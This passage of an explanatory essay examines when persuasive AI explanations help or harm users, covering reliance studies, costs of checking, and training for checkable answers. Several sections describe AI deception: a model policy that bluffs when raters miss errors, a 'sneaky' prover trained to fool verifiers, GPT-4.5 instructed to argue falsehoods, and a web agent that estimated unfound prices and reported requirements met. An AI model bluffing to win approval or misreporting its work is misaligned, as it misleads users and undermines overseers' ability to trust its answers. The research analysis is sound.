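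Part of the shortfall arises because right and wrong answers become harder to tell apart, with d′ falling from 1.21 to 0.27 in this example. But even if d′ had stayed the same, the ratio would have been only about 15, because acceptance of right answers could rise by at most 2 points, while acceptance of wrong answers could rise by up to 20.

A user who has adjusted well to the model gains nothing from persuasion, however accurate the model is. She already accepts answers up to the point, set by her stakes ratio, where accepting slightly more would do as much harm as good. A small push toward acceptance therefore breaks even, and a larger one makes her worse off. Greater accuracy strengthens the case for persuasion only while users are less willing to accept answers than the model's accuracy warrants.

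People's reliance on AI often lags behind its accuracy, as the low uptake of good advice in Berger and colleagues' data suggests. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications and gave some of them an AI that was always right. He told this group that the AI had been correct more than 99% of the time, yet they overrode about 15% of its recommendations. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people also gave the AI's assessments too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information rather than because they distrusted the AI.

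A tenant who knows nothing about leases may come much closer to accepting everything the AI says than either group did because, unlike them, she has no opinion of her own to compare with the AI's.

### Why people check less

In Dell'Acqua's theoretical model, a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can follow it or investigate. Investigating always reveals the truth but takes effort C, measured on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. She therefore investigates only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C.

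Suppose C is 0.1 and the AI is equally reliable on every candidate. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter investigates everyone and is always right. At 95%, she investigates no one, so her accuracy falls to 95%. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI is surer about some candidates than others, so her effort declines gradually as the AI improves. Her accuracy is then U-shaped. It is perfect with a useless AI, because she always investigates, and with a perfect AI, but lower in between. The curve starts high because the model assumes that investigating always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if investigating helps but can still leave her wrong, the curve looks more like a J.

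The recruiter makes no mistake when she stops investigating, because following the 95%-accurate AI is worth 0.95 to her and investigating is worth 0.90 after subtracting her effort. The loss falls on someone else, such as an employer who cares more about avoiding a bad hire than about saving her effort.

Dell'Acqua tested the model with résumés built from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew which candidates were good enough. Each recruiter knew roughly how accurate the AI was and judged 44 résumés, of which the last 32 counted. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

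| Recruiter's help | Right decisions | AI's advice followed | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| AI always right | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters did slightly worse with the 85%-accurate AI than with the 75%-accurate one, but a difference this small could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also counted how confident they were in each decision, the gap was borderline statistically significant. The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI and those with no AI both took about 20 seconds, so the difference arose because the weaker AI made people work longer than usual.

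Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the same results differently, as evidence that the recruiters overrode good advice too often. Recruiters with the better AI lowered its accuracy from 85% to about 74% by intervening. Those with the weaker AI were right about 75% of the time, no better than that AI alone. On this reading, anything that persuaded recruiters to follow the better AI would have helped.

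Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as making "a few mistakes" and the weaker one as making "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected people as much as the percentages did. He thinks the difference in time is more likely to replicate.

Agarwal and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect. Their fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did not cancel the benefit of better information. When people had to make the decision, showing them the AI's full assessment was the best policy.

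A more accurate AI can lower the quality of someone's work, even if she knows exactly how accurate it is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself or hand it to an AI. In one version of the example, she gains 8 from a right result and loses 6 from a wrong one. Suppose she is right 75% of the time, can't spot the AI's errors, and saves effort worth 2 by handing over the task. If the AI is right 55% of the time, she does the work herself, because she would lose an average of 0.20 × 14 = 2.8 from the extra errors, more than the 2 she would save. If the AI improves to 65%, she would lose only 1.4, so she hands the task over, and the accuracy of the finished work drops from 75% to 65%. The danger is greatest with mediocre models, because once the AI passes 75%, its work is better than hers.

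Misjudging the AI creates a danger that lasts longer. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a worker who divides limited time among several projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI always raises her total output, because she can spend the time it saves on more projects. If she overrates it, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range of AI quality, a better AI lowers her output. If she underrates it, her output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. Explanations that make every answer sound certain could cause people to overrate a model in this way, although there is less room to overrate a model that is nearly always right.

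### What careful checking costs

People often check AI output for an employer, who can't easily see how carefully they do it. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, more reliable AI makes careful checking more expensive to motivate, and some firms may do better with a less reliable system. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this a human-AI contracting paradox.

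Suppose a firm pays a worker a reward for each answer that turns out to be right. A careful check costs her $1 worth of effort and catches every error. If she skips it, she loses the reward only when the AI was wrong, so she checks only if

(1 − p) × reward ≥ $1

At 90% accuracy, the reward must be at least $10 per right answer. At 99%, it must be at least $100, even though the AI would have got nearly all of those answers right without her.

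If an error costs the firm $5,000, the 99%-accurate AI costs an average of $50 per answer without checks and $100 with them. The 90%-accurate AI costs $10 with checks. The firm therefore does best with the less accurate AI, even though a $1 check on each of the more accurate AI's answers would prevent an average loss of $50. If an error costs $500, the firm does best with the more accurate AI and no checks, at an average loss of $5 per answer.

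Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem isn't limited to this simple reward. Whenever pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes that workers can't be fined. A firm that could fine workers $100 for each missed error would rarely have to collect, but workers may not accept such terms.

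Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant known errors. If a firm puts errors into 5% of the answers and pays $20 for each one the worker corrects, checking earns her an average of $1 per answer, no matter how accurate the AI is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to look for the wrong things. The firm can reuse mistakes that people have caught before, but these will include few of the errors that convincing explanations conceal.

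Signs of error also make checking cheaper. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look. Well-placed hedges similarly show people which answers to check. Suppose a 99%-accurate model hedges on 50 of its 1,000 answers, and those 50 include 5 of its 10 errors. One in ten of the hedged answers is wrong, so a reward of $10 is enough to make the worker check them. If approval training removes the hedges, she can't tell which answers those are, and the firm has to offer $100 again.

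Even people who are trying to find errors do worse when errors are rare. Psychologists, including Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. For example, someone checking X-ray images of luggage for weapons becomes more willing to conclude that a bag is safe when weapons are rare. If the same happens with written answers, people will accept a larger share of a model's errors as it improves, even if its explanations stay the same. The number of accepted errors could still fall. If people accepted 40% of the errors from a model that is 90% accurate and 70% of the errors from one that is 99% accurate, they would accept 40 errors per thousand answers from the first model and 7 from the second.

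Checking skills may fade as well. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill when they leave the work to it. To keep their skill, they must work actively on at least this share of cases:

γ / ( φ(1 − p) + γ )

Here φ is how fast people learn from the model's failures, and γ is how fast their unused skill fades. If working on half the cases is enough to maintain their skill when the model is 90% accurate, they must work on 91% of cases when it is 99% accurate. The increase is smaller if people also learn from checking right answers, but it disappears only if they learn as much from right answers as from wrong ones.

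Approval training becomes less informative about correctness as accuracy rises, because fewer comparisons pair a right answer with a wrong one. In the earlier example, the share of such comparisons was 18% at 90% accuracy, and it falls to 2% at 99%. Raters also have little reason to keep looking for errors when they find only one in fifty comparisons.

### When "usually right" is an average

A model that is right 99% of the time overall may be much less reliable on a particular question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The model was right 98.3% of the time on short factual questions and 19.3% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. If acceptance changed as it does in the running example, the break-even ratio would be about 17 for the factual questions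 and less than 0.1 for the exam.

The researchers left out the factual questions, which were too easy for the model, and it answered 68.9% of the others correctly. They then selected the questions on which it was least confident and used 122 of them for testing. The model answered only 46 of those correctly, or 38%.

People who saw the model's two most likely answers to these questions, each with a short explanation, answered 38% correctly, compared with 28% for people working alone. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The model's help mainly led people to adopt right answers and did little to help them catch wrong ones.

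Being able to tell when the model was wrong would have helped people even on the questions where it was least accurate. Someone who could always pick the better of the model's answer and the majority answer of unaided people would have been right on 53% of these questions, compared with 38% for the model. Defenders of convincing explanations can fairly reply that these participants, who had no special expertise, did worse alone than the model on these questions, so they would often have gained nothing by rejecting its answers.

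Newer models are more accurate on such tests, but a high average can combine many easy questions with a few hard ones. Suppose a model answers 960 routine questions with 2 errors and 40 hard questions with 8 errors. It is right 99% of the time overall and 80% of the time on the hard questions. If people already accept every routine answer, training can change only how many answers to the hard questions they accept. If acceptance changes as it does in the running example, they would accept 4.8 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. The break-even ratio for all 1,000 answers would be 1.2, the same as for a model that is right 80% of the time on everything.

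### Errors that count as successes

The average accuracy may itself be overestimated if it comes from people whom the explanations have convinced. When raters judge accuracy by reading the answers, they measure how often they approve of them, so any error they miss is counted as a correct answer.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and raters accept all of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They will report an accuracy of 94%. If approval training then leads them to accept 90% of the wrong answers, they will report 99%, although the model is no more accurate. A developer who used that figure to calculate the break-even ratio for users in the running example would get 29.7 instead of 2.7, and would mistake the training's effect on raters for evidence that the training was harmless. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people's approval of the models' output rose while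 accuracy barely changed.

Experience may not correct the mistake. De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* examines whether someone who supervises a machine can learn how good its recommendations are. In one of its examples, a doctor who agrees with the machine's advice not to order a biopsy may never find out that the patient had a tumor, so the error won't count against the machine. Likewise, the tenant may give the assistant a good rating when she reads its answer and learn of the error only when the landlord keeps her deposit.

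Developers can avoid the circularity by verifying a random sample of answers against something other than raters' impressions. A sample of 300 would contain about 30 errors if the model were right 90% of the time and about 3 if it were right 99% of the time, a large enough difference to tell the two apart. Finding out whether people can still notice the errors takes a much larger sample. To estimate f to within about 10 percentage points, developers need roughly 100 wrong answers. They would have to verify about 1,000 answers to find that many at 90% accuracy, and about 10,000 at 99%.

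### When to stop checking

At some level of accuracy, checking every answer costs more than it saves. If a check costs c and catches a share q of the errors, and each caught error avoids harm k, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)qk > c

Huang and colleagues use a similar expression, which they call the verification surplus. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. At 90% accuracy, the check is worthwhile if an error would do more than $25 of harm. At 99% accuracy, that threshold rises to $250. A tenant with a $1,500 deposit at risk should therefore read clause 14 even if the assistant is right 99% of the time. Someone who could lose only $100 should stop checking once accuracy reaches some point between 90% and 99%.

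Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of wrong answers but mistakenly changes 1% of right ones. With a 90%-accurate model, she corrects 80 errors per thousand answers and introduces 9. With a 99%-accurate model, she corrects 8 and introduces about 10, so the answers would be slightly more accurate without her. The recruiters who overrode a perfect AI 15% of the time are an extreme case.

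People may still know things that the AI does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

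In such cases it may be better to divide the work between people and the AI than to have people review everything. The best policy in the fact-checking experiment left only the AI's uncertain cases to people, and showing people the AI's assessment of those cases added almost nothing. Because this policy doesn't require persuading anyone, high accuracy can weaken the case for convincing explanations as well as the case against them, at least where an organization can automate decisions. People still have to make personal decisions themselves, such as whether to give notice on an apartment.

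Dividing the work also requires a model whose confidence is higher when it is right. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues also found that, across all their tasks combined, using confidence to choose between people's answers and the model's raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone. For tasks like these, a developer who wants to stop checking individual answers has to rely on the overall error rate and keep checking random samples in case that rate changes.

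## What changes as raters can check less

Developers give more capable models harder questions, so a model can become more accurate while its raters become less able to check its answers. Raters can only reward correctness when they can recognize it. For example, a rater who has no time to open the tenant's lease and check which explanation of clause 14 is right will prefer whichever one sounds right.

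### When honesty and persuasion earn the same reward

A model that knows the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions could follow either of two policies, or rules for choosing what to write. Under the honest policy, it answers those 900 correctly and admits it doesn't know the rest. Under the merely convincing policy, it gives whatever response raters are most likely to approve. If raters approve every right answer and 30% of admissions of ignorance, the honest policy earns 930 approvals.

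The convincing policy also gives the 900 right answers, and on the other 100 questions it can admit ignorance or bluff. If raters catch 80% of bluffs, bluffing gets 20 approvals and admitting ignorance gets 30, so the model admits ignorance and again gets 930 in total. If raters catch only 10% of bluffs, bluffing gets 90 approvals and the total rises to 990. Bluffing gets more approvals than admitting ignorance once raters miss more than 30% of bluffs. That threshold is lower when raters dislike admissions of ignorance. If they approve only 10% of admissions, they have to catch at least 90% of bluffs to keep the model from bluffing.

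The convincing policy never earns less than the honest one, because it can always copy the honest policy's answers. A developer therefore can't tell from a high approval score which policy a model has learned. If raters could check every training question, the two policies would earn the same reward and might differ only later, on questions that users can't check. If raters hold a false belief and approve of answers that agree with it, the policies can also differ on the 900 questions the model can answer.

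Wen and colleagues' reward model was an extreme case because it had no access to the stories and so couldn't check the answers. Most raters can check something, and even partial checking can change the net effect on users. In the running example, training raised acceptance of right answers from 80% to 95% and acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 90%, for a break-even ratio of 2.7. If raters checked more carefully, so that more errors stayed visible after training, acceptance of wrong answers might rise only to 65%. People would then accept 25 extra wrong answers instead of 50, and the ratio would double to 5.4.

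If people accepted 65% of wrong answers instead of 90%, discrimination would rise slightly rather than fall, with d′ going from 1.09 to about 1.26. The trained explanations would also be the best choice for stakes ratios between about 1.3 and 5.4. At 90%, either people's original judgment or accepting everything was better at every stakes ratio.

### Learning from past answers

People who can't check an answer might still learn how far to trust a model if someone tells them whether its earlier answers were correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. In the largest, 420 psychology undergraduates answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI assistant. About half discussed each question with GPT-4.5, which was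 told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. The rest saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

On the first four questions, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer. For this last question, the researchers chose one that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

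| Kind of advice | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, people showed no sign of learning which assistant to trust. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, people were unsure about the last question, and without feedback the assistant persuaded 88% to 90% of them regardless of its record.

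Feedback protected people from an assistant that had always been wrong, but not from a rare error by one that had always been right. Two-thirds of the people who knew about the perfect record let that assistant persuade them to give up a correct answer. This result is the more relevant one for a model that is usually right. Telling people truthfully that a model is reliable encourages them to accept its right answers, but it can also make them accept more of its errors.

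Raters' own knowledge can partly replace feedback. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to compare true and false arguments in cases where the assistant's record couldn't explain the difference. Among people who had disagreed with it, the assistant persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The researchers estimate that this gap grew with people's confidence in their own answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. It arose mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to persuade. Raters who know little about a subject would therefore give true arguments hardly any advantage over false ones.

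Some of the experiment's results favor explanations. On the first four questions, people without feedback who initially disagreed with the assistant changed their minds in 81% of conversations when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Bare hints persuaded 25% when true and 32% when false. If conversation changed acceptance this much for a model that was right 90% of the time, the break-even ratio would be about 32. People had been fairly sure of their answers to these questions, so they had some knowledge to test the arguments against. Like many earlier studies, though, this compares giving an explanation with giving none.

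In conversation, people could also see the assistant back down. When GPT-4.5 backed down, it persuaded only 8% of those who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% when it held firm. On the questions common to both models, GPT-4.5 backed down in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood. GPT-5 never did, so people talking to the newer model lost a strong sign of error. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may simply be better at following instructions.

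### Explanations that readers can test

Some explanations contain enough for a reader to test the answer without outside help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared explanations on two tasks that might differ in this respect. In one, people worked out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picked the missing shape from eight options. In the other, they answered logic questions from the LSAT. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and randomly assigned 20 people to each kind of help. Everyone who had AI help saw its predicted answer, and some also saw an explanation or the probability the AI gave to each option.

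With the puzzles, people who saw an explanation written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of right predictions but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of any group. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of wrong predictions and agreed with 75.8% of right ones. The differences in correction among the groups were just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and no kind of help led to significantly more right answers than the prediction alone.

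The LSAT results were very different.

| Help with LSAT questions | Agreed with right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanations helped people use its right predictions and correct its wrong ones, although people still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Only the group that saw the explanations did better than the AI's 60% accuracy. If explanations always worked like this, they would be worth having whatever the stakes.

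One possible reason is that the LSAT explanations were easier to check. An LSAT argument is already in words, so a reader can compare each claim in the explanation with the question. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, a reader has to translate it back into shapes, and a reader who finds this tiring may accept the explanation without checking it. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, that the usefulness of explanations depends on the task.

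The medium can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which also used LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Which options the AI explained may matter more. In Cohen and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every LSAT option, while the puzzle explanations supported only the option Claude had picked. A reader who sees the case for each option can notice that a rejected one sounds better. In the lease example, the assistant would have to explain both readings of clause 14, including the one on which only the landlord can give notice.

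This explanation is plausible but untested. The AI model, the length of the explanations and the task all changed together, so the researchers say they can't separate their effects. The AI also gave different kinds of probabilities. On the puzzles, it often spread them across several options, so people could see it was unsure, while on the LSAT questions it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

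An explanation can make people feel they have checked an answer even when it doesn't help them check. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose after the explanation.

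### Checking an agent's work

Checking is harder still when an AI acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps on websites or in files. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people review the work of a web-browsing agent that keeps a written record with screenshots. In one task, 12 people used the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

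The researchers then tried shorter summaries of the agent's work. People recognized wrong final answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who missed errors often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, just as a sensible argument about notice clauses is weak evidence of what clause 14 says.

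For the final experiment, the researchers built a clearer display that marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown and linked it to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the results were wrong. They were right 72.9% of the time with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. When they correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one.

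The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display. Accuracy improved only because they accepted all 24 right results with the new display, up from 22 with the old one. But when people missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment with the new display (4.82 on a seven-point scale) than with the old one (3.64). A more confident user is less likely to seek a second opinion or reconsider.

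The new display relied on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, people saw a green check mark. The researchers think these marks may have contributed to the false confidence. People could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden differences between the displays, since most people wouldn't make that effort in everyday use. With only 12 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

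### Training explanations for checking

Developers can also train models to write explanations that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A larger model, called the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, called the verifier, learned to predict whether they were correct. For each problem, a prompt gave the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. Training rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role.

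In the next round, a new verifier learned from the difficult errors in the sneaky solutions, and the prover had to convince this verifier. Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every right solution (h = 1) and rejecting every wrong one (f = 0), even from a model trained to fool it.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward that worked best was

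- V′ if the solution is right and V′ is positive
- −V′ if the solution is wrong and V′ is positive
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

Suppose a wrong solution scores 3 points above average. Ordinary approval training uses the score as the reward, so the solution would gain 3 points. Under the helpful role's rule it loses 3, so the most convincing errors get the largest penalties. The sneaky role reverses the rewards for right and wrong solutions.

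The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. In the prover-verifier game, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they could check these solutions about as well as those the model had written before training, and many more of the later solutions were right. So a model can learn to write explanations that are both convincing and checkable.

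Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy collapsed to below 20%, then taught a new verifier about the errors before starting the next round. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds. The prover also reached a higher peak accuracy with larger verifiers. Among verifiers up to about a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds to withstand the full training without a collapse. This is close to a direct test of how raters' ability matters when the training stays the same, and the reward produced right answers for longer when the verifier was better at checking.

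The verifier could be too weak or too strong for the full game with both roles. When the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and people found the solutions hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions, but these were also hard to follow. The researchers didn't tune every setting, so other settings might have worked better. In a pilot test with design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as those errors became subtler.

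The method also depends on knowing the right answers during training. The developer still has to verify answers, but does so beforehand on practice problems so that users can check new solutions more easily. The researchers trained on only one kind of problem, so it is unknown whether the method would also make answers easier to check when the right answer isn't known, such as how a court would read an unusual lease.

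Training for checkable explanations also lowered accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover in the 2024 study reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The more checkable model can still be the better choice. Suppose people accept everything from the 80% model because they can't follow its solutions, but accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from the 60% model. Out of 1,000 answers from each, they would accept 800 right and 200 wrong from the 80% model, and 540 right and 80 wrong from the 60% model. The 60% model is better if the stakes ratio, the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the benefit of accepting a right one, is above about 2.2.

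Kim and Lee largely removed this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the same final answer. On grade-school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary game.

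The solver is right 57% of the time, so a translator that keeps every answer has to rewrite many wrong ones. Rewarding it for making those convincing would recreate the original problem. Kim and Lee therefore used a rule like the one above, which penalizes the translator when it makes a wrong answer especially convincing to the verifier. They found the translations shorter and better organized but did not test whether people could tell which answers were right.

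### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole argument. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The next day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

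None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers can easily miss a sign error in a long, fluent proof because the text around it can look normal. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can't get a bad step past it by improving the wording. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repairs to proofs and corrections to statements. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomes mathematicians' scrutiny and withdraws papers it can't repair.

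Readers still need to know what the computer checked. According to Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, about 38 of 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript's headline result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), who quotes this passage, believes that the code for another manuscript has the same limitation.

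When a paper comes with Lean code, the code does not verify the main result in about 13% of cases, even though everything it does prove may be correct. A reader who sees the code could easily assume that a computer has checked the main result. The Xena post therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Lean itself can also have faults, and its developers recently fixed a bug in the part that decides whether a proof is valid. Even so, confirming that a formal statement matches the theorem in the paper takes a mathematician much less reading than checking the entire proof.

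AI is also making this kind of checking more widely available. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a mathematician's use of AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions for others. According to Taylor, any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do the same. So raters don't always become less able to check as models improve, because in mathematics the same advances that produce longer and harder proofs also help people verify them.

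Lean can only check claims that someone has stated in its formal language, and few everyday questions can be stated that way. A tenant could ask a second AI model to check the first one's reading of her lease. But the second model might make the same mistake, and she would have to judge its explanation too, so her best check is still to read clause 14 herself.

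## What changes as errors become more costly

A model can be equally accurate in two uses with very different stakes. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time answers 1,000 questions about recipe substitutions and 1,000 about doses of a children's fever medicine. In each set, approval training leads people to accept 135 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones, as in the running example, so the break-even ratio is 2.7 for both.

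A right answer about replacing buttermilk saves a trip to the shop worth $5, and a wrong one spoils a $10 cake. The stakes ratio is 2, and the training brings a net gain of $175. A right answer about the medicine saves a call to a pharmacist worth $10, while a wrong one does $2,000 of harm on average. The stakes ratio is then 200, and the same training does $98,650 of net harm. With these changes in acceptance, the model would have to be right 99.85% of the time for the training to break even.

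Unless the developer arranges otherwise, the reward model in approval training learns from a comparison of two recipes by the same formula as from a comparison of two doses.

The example also assumes that people accept doses as readily as recipes. If they were more careful with doses, and training raised acceptance of wrong ones by less than 0.7 percentage points while still raising acceptance of right ones by 15 points, the training would be worthwhile even at a ratio of 200.

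### Whether people grow more careful

People seem to become warier of AI in general when more depends on a decision. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (2026), Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues asked 150 students to choose a company's adviser, either a consultant whose advice succeeded 60% of the time or a computer program whose advice succeeded 70% of the time. When little depended on the decision, 17.3% chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% when the company's survival depended on it. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

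This extra caution made good decisions less likely, because the program was the better adviser. Defenders of convincing explanations can therefore argue that people need more persuading when the stakes are high. But the students only had to choose between two advisers, and never had to notice that a particular piece of advice was wrong.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how readily people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask for the AI's answer declined 6% of the time. In the second, the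 figures were 44% and 3%.

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know." The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Fourth, with a reminder of the payments at each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
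| Fifth, with reminders and the AI's answer always shown | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Financial incentives restored a little of the caution and led people to ask the AI less often and get more answers right. In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants with AI answered correctly 11% of the time and paid participants with AI 16%, compared with 27% for paid participants without AI. These averages imply that paid participants lost about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

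Payments in the experiments were small, and a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so the stakes ratio was 1. People might be much more careful with a child's medicine. The experiments also could not show any benefit from correct advice, because the AI gave almost none. If it had been right 90% of the time, following it would have earned 8 cents per question on average, and it would have been sensible to stop answering "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop giving that answer as readily when the AI is usually right.

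In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants attempted puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. If these effects held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, access would be worthwhile as long as the harm from an extra mistake was less than about 16 times the benefit of an extra right answer. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of this research, accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

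In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid about half the participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share of right advice followed from 87.6% to 92.2% and lowered the share of wrong advice followed from 80.0% to 57.7%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′, rose from about 0.31 to 1.22.

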